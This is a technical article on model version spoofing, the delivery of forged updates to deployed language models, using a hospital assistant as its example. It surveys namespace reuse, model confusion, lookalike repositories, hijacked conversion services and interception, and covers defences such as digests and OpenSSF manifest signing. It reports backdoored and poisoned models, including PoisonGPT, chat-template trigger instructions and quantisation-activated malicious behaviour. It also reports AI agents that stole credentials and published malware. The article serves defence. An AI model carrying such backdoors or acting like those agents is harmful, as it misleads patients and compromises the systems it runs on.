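# Model version spoofing: forged model updates and version requests in deployed language models

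## What model version spoofing is and where updates enter a deployed LLM

Model version spoofing is an attack in which someone gets a deployed language model's update process to accept a fake model update as a genuine new version. An organisation receives a large language model (LLM) as a set of files. The biggest files hold the weights, the billions of numbers that come out of training and determine how the model answers. An organisation that runs a model on its own servers downloads these files, and downloads new ones whenever it moves to a newer release. Anyone who can replace the files in that download can change how the model behaves without changing the application around it, so users see the same interface as before.

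The term "model version spoofing" comes from Nagaraja and Bahsi's February 2025 paper, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, which lists possible attacks on the components of a hospital's medical assistant. In this attack on the LLM, an attacker delivers fake updates "by manipulating communication channels or versioning requests". Nagaraja and Bahsi fear this could lead to faulty medical advice that endangers patients. Manipulating a channel means interfering with the path along which the update files travel. They do not explain what a versioning request is, but it probably means the exchange in which the hospital's software finds out which version is current and requests it.

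They used STRIDE, a checklist in Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* that covers six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering (changing data without authorisation), repudiation (denying having taken an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws the system as a diagram of data flows and checks each element for the kinds of threat that could arise there.

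STRIDE is more than 25 years old and long predates language models, but its age matters little here because fetching an update is an ordinary software operation. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) proposes a new checklist for the LLM parts of a system, with entries such as prompt injection (inserting unauthorized instructions into the model's input), but keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole. In its example diagram, the system downloads its weights from Hugging Face, a public hub for downloading models.

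### The path of an update through the hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted their assistant from openCHA, an open-source framework for conversational health agents. A patient or clinician types a question into a web application. Coordinating software called the orchestrator gathers patient records, translations and reference material, builds a prompt from them and sends it to the LLM. In openCHA, an outside provider hosts the LLM. They replaced it with a pre-trained model that the hospital imports from a supplier, such as the French company Mistral, and runs itself. This change adds an update path to the diagram.

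The path starts at a third-party repository that holds the model versions and is outside the hospital's control. A process inside the hospital, Model Deployment & Versioning, retrieves weights and updates from the repository at long but regular intervals to keep the LLM current, and places them in the model store. The store also keeps the version information that determines which model handles queries. The path ends at the running LLM, and a separate monitoring process logs its performance.

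A STRIDE analyst also draws trust boundaries on the diagram. Components inside the same boundary are treated as trusted and mostly left out of the analysis, while any data flow that crosses a boundary is suspect. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight boundaries. One contains only the repository, which they mark as untrusted, noting that external model updates could introduce malicious code. Another contains the deployment process and the model store, which are assumed to trust each other.

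In this threat model, a fake update that the deployment process accepts at retrieval meets no further check of its origin. It enters the model store as one more version, and by assumption nobody examines that step. The weights could in principle be checked again at the LLM's own boundary, when they are loaded from the store into the running model. But that boundary is described in terms of the LLM's inputs and outputs, and no check of the weights is listed there. The monitoring process might detect odd behaviour afterwards, but it doesn't check where the weights came from.

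The diagram assumes that the hospital uses the imported model without fine-tuning (further training on its own data), so every legitimate new version comes from outside. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude poisoned training data because the hospital has no control over the training. For the repository, they are concerned with whether updates come from a legitimate source and whether the hospital can verify and track what it received. They leave tampering inside the repository to service-level agreements, the contracts in which a supplier commits to a standard of service. That is reasonable for a commercial supplier, but it is harder to see how it covers an open model from a public hub, which usually comes with no service contract and a licence that disclaims all warranty.

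The paper has very little on the attack itself. One sentence defines it and a table row repeats much the same content, neither with a citation. The researchers ran no experiment and left countermeasures to future work. Their diagram has 49 elements (five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores), but they had room to publish the analysis of only four. The threat is listed under one of these, the LLM, which would give the bad advice. The published analysis leaves out the components that would let the fake update in, which are the repository, the deployment process, the model store and the flow that carries the update. The same two researchers have since built attack trees and risk scores for the assistant in Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, and again in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026).

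### What an update contains

Nagaraja and Bahsi mention model weights and updates but do not describe the files involved. A release usually contains several model artefacts, which are the files delivered as part of the model.

| Part of the update | What it does | What an attacker could change with a fake one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Turn a prompt into an answer | The model's knowledge and behaviour, in general or on chosen topics |
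| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and turns its output back into text | The match between what the user reads and what the model processes |
| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and its default settings | How the software assembles and runs the model |
| Chat template | Puts markers around each message to separate instructions, questions and earlier answers | The instructions that reach the model along with every question |
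| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to a base model | The model's behaviour, with the base weights left intact |
| Loading code | Reads the files into memory and builds the model | What else runs on the hospital's server |

Not every release has all six. Adapters often come from someone other than the publisher of the base model. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a widely used list of LLM security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes a scenario in which an attacker infiltrates an adapter's supplier and alters the adapter before it reaches the deployment. The software around the model needs updates too. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026), from University Hospital Bonn, lists container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) and model-loading code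 among the risks of a local installation.

Malicious loading code is a familiar kind of malware, and security staff have tools for finding it. Altered weights are harder to detect because they are just numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them that the model will now recommend the wrong drug. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" for this reason and expects little from inspecting the files. The hospital is left with the more modest task of establishing that the files are the ones the publisher released.

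### False identity and changed content

That can fail in two ways, which STRIDE treats separately. A Microsoft teaching chart matches spoofing to authentication, which means knowing whom or what one is dealing with, and tampering to integrity, which means that data has not changed. In the chart's Windows examples, something that pretends to be the system file ntdll.dll is spoofing, while modifying a library file on the disk is tampering.

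The same distinction applies to models. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the model WizardLM is no longer available, and an attacker publishes a fake under the same name that contains malware and a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. The fake has a false identity, but the attacker need not have altered any genuine file. PoisonGPT, which OWASP lists as direct tampering, was a real demonstration whose creators changed a model's parameters directly and uploaded the result to Hugging Face.

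An attack on an update will often combine the two, since an attacker who has altered the weights still needs the hospital to believe they came from the publisher. This makes the classification somewhat unstable. In 2025, Nagaraja and Bahsi could classify the threat as spoofing because they had drawn the LLM as a process. They also considered drawing it as a data store, and STRIDE does not apply spoofing to data stores. In the 2026 *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, they put the replacement of a deployed model under "model tampering" and note that it can go undetected where signatures or version checks are missing. The category makes little difference to a hospital, but it does matter that a system can check for changed content without checking for false identity, or the reverse.

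### Digests and signatures

The check for changed content uses a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3 and the rest of it is just as different. Altering one number in a weights file of several hundred gigabytes changes its digest just as much. An attacker trying files blindly would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match the digest of a given file.

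Suppose a publisher releases a weights file W and announces its digest, d = H(W), where H is the hash function. A hospital downloads a file W′, computes H(W′) and compares the result with d. If the two differ, an attacker or a download error has changed the file. If they match, W′ is the file d was computed from.

The comparison reliably detects a fake only if the hospital got d from a source the attacker doesn't control. Publishers often show the digest on the same page as the file, so an attacker who controls that page can replace both, and the fake will pass the check. A matching digest shows that the file's content hasn't changed since the digest was computed, but it doesn't show who published the file.

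A digital signature ties the digest to a person or organisation. The publisher generates two matching keys, keeps the private key k secret and gives the public key K to everyone. The publisher then computes a signature, s = Sign(k, d), from the private key and the digest, and sends it with the file. The hospital runs Verify(K, H(W′), s). By design this succeeds only if the holder of k signed exactly that digest. The attacker can still replace the file and the digest, but cannot produce a matching signature without k.

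The attacker can sign the fake with their own key, and the check would then succeed under the attacker's public key. The hospital therefore has to know the publisher's public key beforehand, from a source the attacker does not control. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is good or that it is the newest version, since last year's release still has a valid signature.

OWASP recommends both file hashes and signing because published models carry no strong assurance of their origin. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, complicates these checks for hospitals. Nowak and colleagues needed a quantised version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, to run it on a server with eight graphics processors. Quantisation produces new files with new digests, so the original publisher's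 signature does not cover them. The hospital has to trust whoever did the conversion or do it in-house.

### Three ways to deploy a model, and why hospitals run their own

How much model version spoofing concerns an organisation depends on how it gets its model. Nagaraja and Bahsi distinguish three ways: using an outside provider's model through a programming interface (API), importing a pre-trained model, and designing and training one in-house.

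A hospital that uses an outside API receives no model files, so it has no updates to accept or refuse. The provider decides when the model changes. The 2026 review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* lists limited control over versions, at least with some vendors, among the drawbacks of cloud models. The nearest equivalent of a forged update is a fake API endpoint, a server that poses as the provider's.

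A hospital that imports a model picks the version, tests it and decides when to switch. It also has to check that the files are genuine, which an API provider does out of the customer's sight.

An organisation that trains its own model has no outside publisher for an attacker to impersonate. It still has to move new weights from the machines that train the model to the machines that run it, so an internal update path remains, and it becomes responsible for the training data. Few hospitals are likely to train their own models. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, consider training from scratch impractical for most developers because of the computing power and data it requires.

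Hospitals therefore mostly choose between an API and an imported model, and the choice usually depends on whether patient data can leave the hospital's network, as a cloud model requires. According to Nowak and colleagues, hospitals in many countries do not allow external LLM services to handle clinical data. The Bonn system began with a one-week pilot among 22 radiologists in July 2025 and is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees, approved to process patient records that still contain names.

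Running a language model locally is expensive. In *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026) describe a local Llama model from Meta at the university hospital in Magdeburg, where 322 employees had registered to use it. They put the cost at €150 per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), about ten times what a public cloud service charges. They think institutions may accept this cost in return for control over their data and independence from outside providers. Many hospitals also lack the computing equipment that larger models need, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tests six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on records from a Swiss hospital. Local models can also perform worse. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*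 (2026), a study of radiology reports, the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, though according to the study they offer more control over data and versions.

Privacy is thus the main reason hospitals have their own update path, and it also shapes how they defend it. The threat Nowak and colleagues describe from malicious weights or loading code is hidden code that sends patient data out of the hospital. The main defences they list are an isolated internal network and a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic. These are sound measures against a leak, but they don't stop a fake model that only gives wrong answers. The list covers selected threats and only the primary defence for each, so Bonn may well check its downloads in other ways too.

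## How a fake model reaches a deployment through a compromised channel

Nagaraja and Bahsi do not say how an attacker would manipulate the channel between the repository and the hospital. Security companies have documented several ways to do it, and criminals regularly use at least one. The program that downloads the model (the client) usually requests it by name, so the attacker only has to make that name lead to other files. Few of the documented methods involve tampering with a network connection.

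| Route | What the client relies on | The missing check | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned publisher name | A name that once belonged to the real publisher | Whether the same publisher still owns it | Researchers' demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
| Private name on a public hub | A folder name that should exist on the local disk | Whether the files came from the disk or the internet | Researchers' demonstration with a large company's sample code |
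| Lookalike publisher | A familiar model name and a convincing page | Whether the real publisher owns the account | Several real attacks in 2026 |
| Stolen credentials or a hijacked service | The real publisher's page on the real hub | Whether the publisher approved these files | Researchers' demonstration, and a real breach of Hugging Face with no sign of altered models |
| Interception, bad mirror or fake endpoint | A network address | Whether the server is genuine and the files unchanged | A familiar attack on ordinary software, with little evidence for models |

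### Publisher names that change hands

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name with the publisher first, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. If a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name. An attacker who does so can upload a different model under the original model's name. Every program that still requests the old name then downloads the attacker's files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack model namespace reuse.

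Unit 42 explains this with an invented publisher, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error, and somebody may notice before an attacker takes the name. The attack is harder to notice if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before DentalAI's account is deleted. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, even after the deletion. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops working and the same requests fetch the attacker's model. The requests never fail, so a clinic that used the model would have no reason to suspect a change.

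The researchers tried this on two commercial clouds. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models, with a green check mark beside those that Google has verified as deployable. Some of the verified models had publishers that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of these publishers' names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own servers, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave the researchers access to the container running the model, although the container had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint and therefore initial access to the customer's Azure environment.

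Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also offered several models with reusable names, and Unit 42 found such names in thousands of open-source projects. A customer of one of these catalogues could receive a fake without dealing with Hugging Face directly. The check mark on Vertex AI offered no protection against this, because it showed that the model would run there, not who currently owned its name.

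Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap on Vertex AI, though an attacker who registers a missing publisher's name between scans could go undetected. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but considers the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

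Unit 42 mainly advises pinning, which here means requesting one exact commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain that commit, so the download should fail, whereas a client that gives only the name gets the latest version. Unit 42 also advises organisations with sensitive systems to scan a model once, copy it to storage they control and load it from there. Both measures work well for a model that stays the same, but a hospital that wants the next release has to choose a new commit and check again who owns the name.

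### A private name that exists on the public hub

A client can also contact the public hub by accident. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, accepts either the name of a model on the hub or the path of a local folder, and the two can look identical. For example, "checkpoints/some-model" could be a folder inside "checkpoints" or a model from a publisher called "checkpoints". The library uses the local folder if it exists and otherwise downloads whatever model has that name on the hub.

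Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how an attacker could exploit this by registering common folder names as Hugging Face usernames. The company, which sells software security tools, modelled the name on dependency confusion, an older attack in which a public software package takes the place of a private one with the same name. Model Confusion works only if the local model is missing, the path has exactly two parts and isn't marked as local, and the client is free to download. Hugging Face also forbids some characters in usernames, such as the underscore, so an attacker can't register folder names that contain them.

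Code from two large companies has met these conditions. Checkmarx found official sample code from a Fortune 500 company that loaded a model from "checkpoints", a common folder name for models saved during training, but did not include the model. Anyone who ran the sample as published would have fetched a model from the hub user "checkpoints", and that username was free. Checkmarx registered it and showed that the sample would then run code from its own model. The company corrected its code within a day. A Fortune 100 company's code had the same weakness with a folder called "outputs".

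Checkmarx registered several more such names to keep them from attackers. Hugging Face then temporarily locked Checkmarx's account for breaking the terms of service. Unknown users already held other such names, including "output", "tmp" and "pretrained". Checkmarx saw no malicious activity from these users but could not tell why they had chosen those names. It reported the issue to Hugging Face in October 2025.

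A hospital would probably be most at risk when moving to a new server or recovering from backup, when the model folder is briefly not where the software expects it. Instead of giving the usual missing-file error, the library might silently load a stranger's model. A simple fix is to explicitly restrict the code to local files. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic, like the one at Bonn, would also stop the download.

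### Lookalike publishers

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the Moon. The company called the altered model PoisonGPT and published it under the name "EleuterAI", with the h missing. Mithril wanted to show that a model could carry a planted falsehood and otherwise behave normally, and it put no malware in the model.

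The lookalike models of 2026 are ordinary crime. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one of the best documented cases. On 7 May the AI security company found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model from a publisher called Open-OSS. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a loading script. The script produced fake training output, then fetched malware that steals saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The name of the function that fetched the malware suggested that it verified checksums. On Linux, the usual system for model servers, the attack failed without an error message.

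The malware itself was stored outside the repository. The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack at any time without changing the digest of any file on Hugging Face. Pinning the repository to one commit would therefore not have protected users.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these figures were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two automatically generated patterns. HiddenLayer does not say how many computers were infected. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Another account had uploaded six models with nearly the same script about two weeks earlier, under names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

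A campaign in the autumn targeted machines more like those that hospitals use. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security traced to seven Hugging Face accounts. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open model, and targeted people who run models on their own graphics servers. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware, and some variants also gave the attacker remote access. A later variant could break out of its container, the isolated environment in which the model runs, and take over the host server.

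Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the code because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. As with Privacy Filter, the download count is a poor measure of the number of victims. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker earned about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

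The real case that most resembles a fake update happened in November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face by the security site malspark. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. On 22 November, one of the accounts uploaded two models with a Windows remote-access program attached to the end of the weights file, where the software that runs models never reads. At that point nothing would have activated the program. On 26 November the attacker updated the chat templates of both models, and after that each reply began with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Someone who had tested the first version and then accepted updates automatically would have received the version with the command. The same account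 also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon, presumably to be there first when users searched for them.

These fakes all work only if a person picks the wrong name. A hospital's update process that requests the same publisher's model every month will not fetch a lookalike by itself. The risk arises when staff choose a model for the first time, move to a successor with a new name, or look for a quantised copy that fits their hardware.

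### Stolen credentials and hijacked services

If an attacker can write to the real publisher's page, a client can request the correct model from the correct account and still receive forged files. Checking the publisher's name carefully catches lookalike accounts, but it doesn't catch this attack because the name is genuine.

One way to get that access is through a service that many publishers use. Older models built with PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, come in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only a model's weights and a description of them, and offered a service that converts old models. A user entered a repository's name, and a bot converted the weights and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change to accept or reject. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that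 anyone could request a conversion of any repository, including other people's.

HiddenLayer found that the conversion service opened old files in a way that ran any code inside them. An attacker could therefore submit a malicious file, take over the service and steal the bot's credentials. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the attacker could then send malicious pull requests to any repository on the platform. A publisher that accepted what looked like a routine conversion would have released the attacker's weights under its own name. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* adds that users who converted private models had to enter their access tokens, which an attacker could also have stolen.

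The fault here was in the conversion tool, not the safer format. The tool has to open dangerous files in order to convert them, and Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security consultancy's review of the safetensors library, had already listed it as vulnerable to code execution.

In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploaded data. An autonomous AI agent then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI soon revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, and its checks found its container images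 and software packages clean.

That statement is reassuring, but Hugging Face published it in the same week it detected the intrusion, while it was still working out whether customer data was affected. An intruder with write access to a hub's storage could change the files under any name. A user could detect the change by checking the publisher's signature or a digest recorded before the intrusion, but not by checking the publisher's name.

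Attackers can also steal credentials from publishers' own computers. The malware behind the fake Privacy Filter collected access tokens and developers' server login keys, so a victim who published models could have lost control of them. HiddenLayer does not report that anyone used stolen credentials in this way.

### Interception, mirrors and fake endpoints

In its most literal sense, "manipulating communication channels" means interception. The client sends the right request to the right address, but an attacker between the client and the server replaces the response. In DNS spoofing, the attacker falsifies the lookup that turns a hub's web address into a server's numerical address, so the client connects to a different machine.

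Encrypted web connections make this difficult. Before a download starts, the server has to present a valid certificate for the hub's address, which an attacker's server normally doesn't have. The attack works if certificate checking is switched off in the client, or if the client accepts a certificate it shouldn't. Both are plausible in a hospital. Many organisations pass encrypted traffic through their own inspection system, whose certificate every computer on the network accepts, and an attacker who controls that system can alter a download. Staff who keep getting certificate errors from such a system may turn the check off. The script in the fake Privacy Filter also turned off certificate checking before it fetched its instructions.

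A mirror is a server that offers copies of another hub's models. Its certificate shows that the client has reached the mirror, but not that the mirror's copy matches the original. The cloud catalogues that Unit 42 examined have the same weakness, since they can pass on a fake from Hugging Face to customers who trust Google or Microsoft. So do the quantised copies that volunteers make of popular models. Pillar Security, an AI security company, counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, many of them redistributed by third parties.

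An attacker can redirect a cloud customer's requests to a fake API endpoint by changing the address in the application's settings or by DNS spoofing. The attacker can then answer with any model and receives every prompt, including any patient records in it. The customer's API key doesn't prevent this because it only identifies the customer. The application can confirm that it has reached the real provider only by checking the server's certificate.

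In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out that systems built on LLMs inherit the threats of ordinary software. Interception is one of these threats, and a model file is no harder to intercept than any other download. The criminals of 2026 didn't need to intercept anything, because uploading a fake to a public hub is free and makes it available to everyone, whereas intercepting a hospital's traffic requires a position in or near its network. An attacker already inside the network might find it easier to change files on the way from the deployment process to the model store, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume to be safe.

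### Code that runs at load and weights that only answer

Unlike most of the criminals' fakes, PoisonGPT carried no malware. The two kinds of fake do different damage, and a hospital has to look for each differently.

A model can run code on the server in several ways as it loads. The oldest uses the pickle format. Rapid7, a security company, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install programs that gave them remote control of the victim's computer. Models can also come with their own Python files, which Transformers runs only if the user allows it. The Qwen2 fakes depended on users allowing this, and their code ran before any model had loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of code execution across hubs including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

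Refusing to run a model's own code has not always been enough. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker hide code in a model's configuration file. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), loading a model in the usual way ran the hidden code, even for users who had forbidden the model's own code. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

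Weights in a safe format contain no executable code, so neither a malware scanner nor a firewall will stop altered ones. Testing the model can also miss the alteration. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that trains a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once someone quantises it. The attack was tested on three LLMs and nine types of quantisation in GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally. Quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points, the rate of planted content by up to 85.0 and the rate of refusals of harmless requests by up to 30.1. A hospital that quantises a model in-house to avoid trusting a stranger's copy could therefore activate the attack itself, so it would have to test the quantised model as well as the original.

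The chat template falls between code and weights. It is a small script that runs, but it usually affects only the text that reaches the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added hidden instructions to a template that took effect only when a prompt contained certain trigger phrases. Other prompts got normal answers, and the weights were unchanged. A hospital that compared only the digest of a separate weights file would not notice the change. Unlike weights, though, a template is readable, so someone who inspects it can find the added instructions. The November attackers have already used altered templates to get malware onto people's computers.

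None of these attacks carried altered weights into a deployment. Criminals may see no profit in altering weights, since a stolen password or a hijacked graphics server earns money and a wrong answer about a drug usually doesn't. But the companies that found the 2026 fakes were looking for malicious code, and most of their searches would have missed a model that only gives wrong answers. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. AI agents may make all of these attacks easier. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published fake models in November to steal credentials. The agent infected its own machine 14 seconds after the first upload, and the security company JFrog found no other victims.

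### How developers adopt models that scanners have flagged

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) suggests that warnings on model hubs often fail to keep dangerous models out of working software. The researchers, from Adelaide University, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub, in software packages, in the records of fine-tuned models and in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

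Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one GitHub repository. In total, 5,040 repositories mentioned them 21,313 times, and 111 of them also produced software packages, 185 in all. In addition, 1,239 Spaces used at least one flagged model. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the models into 419 new ones, which together had 22,963 downloads. Medalpaca-7b, a model for medical questions, was one of the most reused, with 32 fine-tuned variants.

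A model's problems can persist in models derived from it. The researchers traced one flagged model, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, to 449 repositories, 82 Spaces and 24 fine-tuned variants. Only four of the variants had switched to safetensors, while the others kept the older format that can run code. A hospital that downloads a fine-tuned model may never see the warning on the original model.

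These numbers do not count fake models, because Protect AI flags files that could run code or contain a backdoor, including some from well-known publishers. The most widely reused flagged model was YOLO11, an image recognition model published by its developer, Ultralytics. The most frequently mentioned was a model published by Hugging Face that developers mostly use in automated software tests. A model's name in a public repository also doesn't mean that anyone runs the code, let alone in a hospital.

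Nguyen and colleagues also examined how code handles the models in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. Their software extracted the most frequent patterns around each model's name, and they sorted these patterns into four types. In the simplest, the developer passes the name straight to the loading function. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. This method would miss a precaution that only a few developers take, and some organisations may check models before the code runs. But checks that were common in the code itself should have shown up.

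## Signing model files and checking the signature

A signature on the weights file alone leaves the rest of a release unprotected. Fogel and colleagues, for example, changed a model's answers through its chat template without changing the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source security, has developed a way to sign all of a model's files together. It launched version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the file format as a separate standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, so that other programmers could build their own tools for it.

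### What the signature file contains

The signing program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and digest in a manifest. The publisher signs the whole manifest, and the program saves the result as a small separate file, named model.sig by default, which the publisher distributes with the model. Signing doesn't alter the model's own files.

Suppose a model has n files, f₁ to fₙ, at the paths p₁ to pₙ. The manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}, where H is the hash function. The publisher signs M with their private key k, which gives the signature s = Sign(k, M). If someone changes, renames, adds or removes a file, the folder no longer matches M.

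Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the signature file as three nested layers. The innermost layer is a statement in a standard format called in-toto, and it holds the manifest. The middle layer is an envelope containing the statement and the signature. The outer layer adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

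Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, also explains why older signing methods suit models badly. If a publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine genuine files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's tokenizer, and every file will pass the signature check. If the publisher signs all the files as one package, a small configuration change requires signing and distributing the whole package again. A signed manifest ties the files together but leaves them as separate downloads.

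The manifest leaves out some files. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the program by default skips the housekeeping files of Git, the version control system that model hubs use. Publishers can exclude others, such as the README. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher excluded, and the checking program can skip them automatically. Anyone can alter excluded files without breaking the signature, so a hospital should make sure the software loads none of them.

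### Checking a model step by step

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains the OpenSSF program. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes checking the signature first, then the files. For a full check, a hospital must establish four things before it loads a model.

1. The signature fits the manifest. If it doesn't, someone has changed one or the other, and the digests in the manifest are worthless.
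2. The signer is the publisher the hospital expects. With a bare key this is part of the first step, because the signature only fits under the public key that the hospital supplies.
3. A fresh digest of every file matches the one in the manifest.
4. No listed file is missing, and the folder contains no file that the manifest doesn't list.

Red Hat used Granite, an open model from IBM, to show what happens when a file is missing. The signed model passed the signature check, then failed it after Red Hat deleted the configuration file.

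By default, the check also fails if the folder contains an extra file. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore such files as an addition in version 1.1.0. The option helps when other programs leave harmless files in the folder, but it would also let through a file that an attacker added. If the loading software reads that file, for example as a chat template, the model can behave differently even though every signed file is genuine.

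The checking program can itself have faults. In version 1.0, a bug made the command-line program report success even after a failed check. A person might have noticed the contradictory messages, but an automated update process that checked only the program's exit code would have deployed the fake. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1, but a hospital would still benefit from repeating Red Hat's demonstration on its own system to confirm that the check blocks a damaged model.

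### A changed weights file

In this example, a model has four files, and the publisher has split its weights into two parts. An attacker replaces the second part and leaves everything else unchanged, including the signature file. The digests here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
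| config.json | 51c0 | 51c0 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | e87a | e87a | Match |
| weights-1.safetensors | 0b3f | 0b3f | Match |
| weights-2.safetensors | 94d2 | c61e | Changed |

The manifest and its signature are genuine, so the signature matches the manifest and the signer is the right publisher. The third step reveals the attack because the digest of the second weights file doesn't match the one in the manifest.

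The attacker might therefore edit the manifest too, replacing 94d2 with c61e. All four digests now match, but the publisher signed the old manifest, so the signature doesn't match the edited one and the check fails at the first step.

A cruder approach is to delete the signature file, which leaves the hospital with an unsigned model, like most of those on public hubs. If the hospital's update process accepts unsigned models, the attacker has avoided the check. A hospital that knows its publisher signs every release should refuse any unsigned release.

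### A fake that the attacker has signed

Now suppose the attacker replaces the weights, writes a new manifest for the altered folder and signs it with their own key. The signature fits the manifest, all the digests match, and no file is missing or extra, so three of the four steps pass. The hospital detects the fake only when it compares the signer with the publisher it expected.

As with a single signed file, the hospital must already know the publisher's identity from a source other than the download. The attacker can write any name in the model's description, and the signature file may contain the attacker's public key. A program that took the key from that file would accept any signed fake. For this reason, the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* says that verification has "no sensible defaults", and the user has to state which key or identity to expect.

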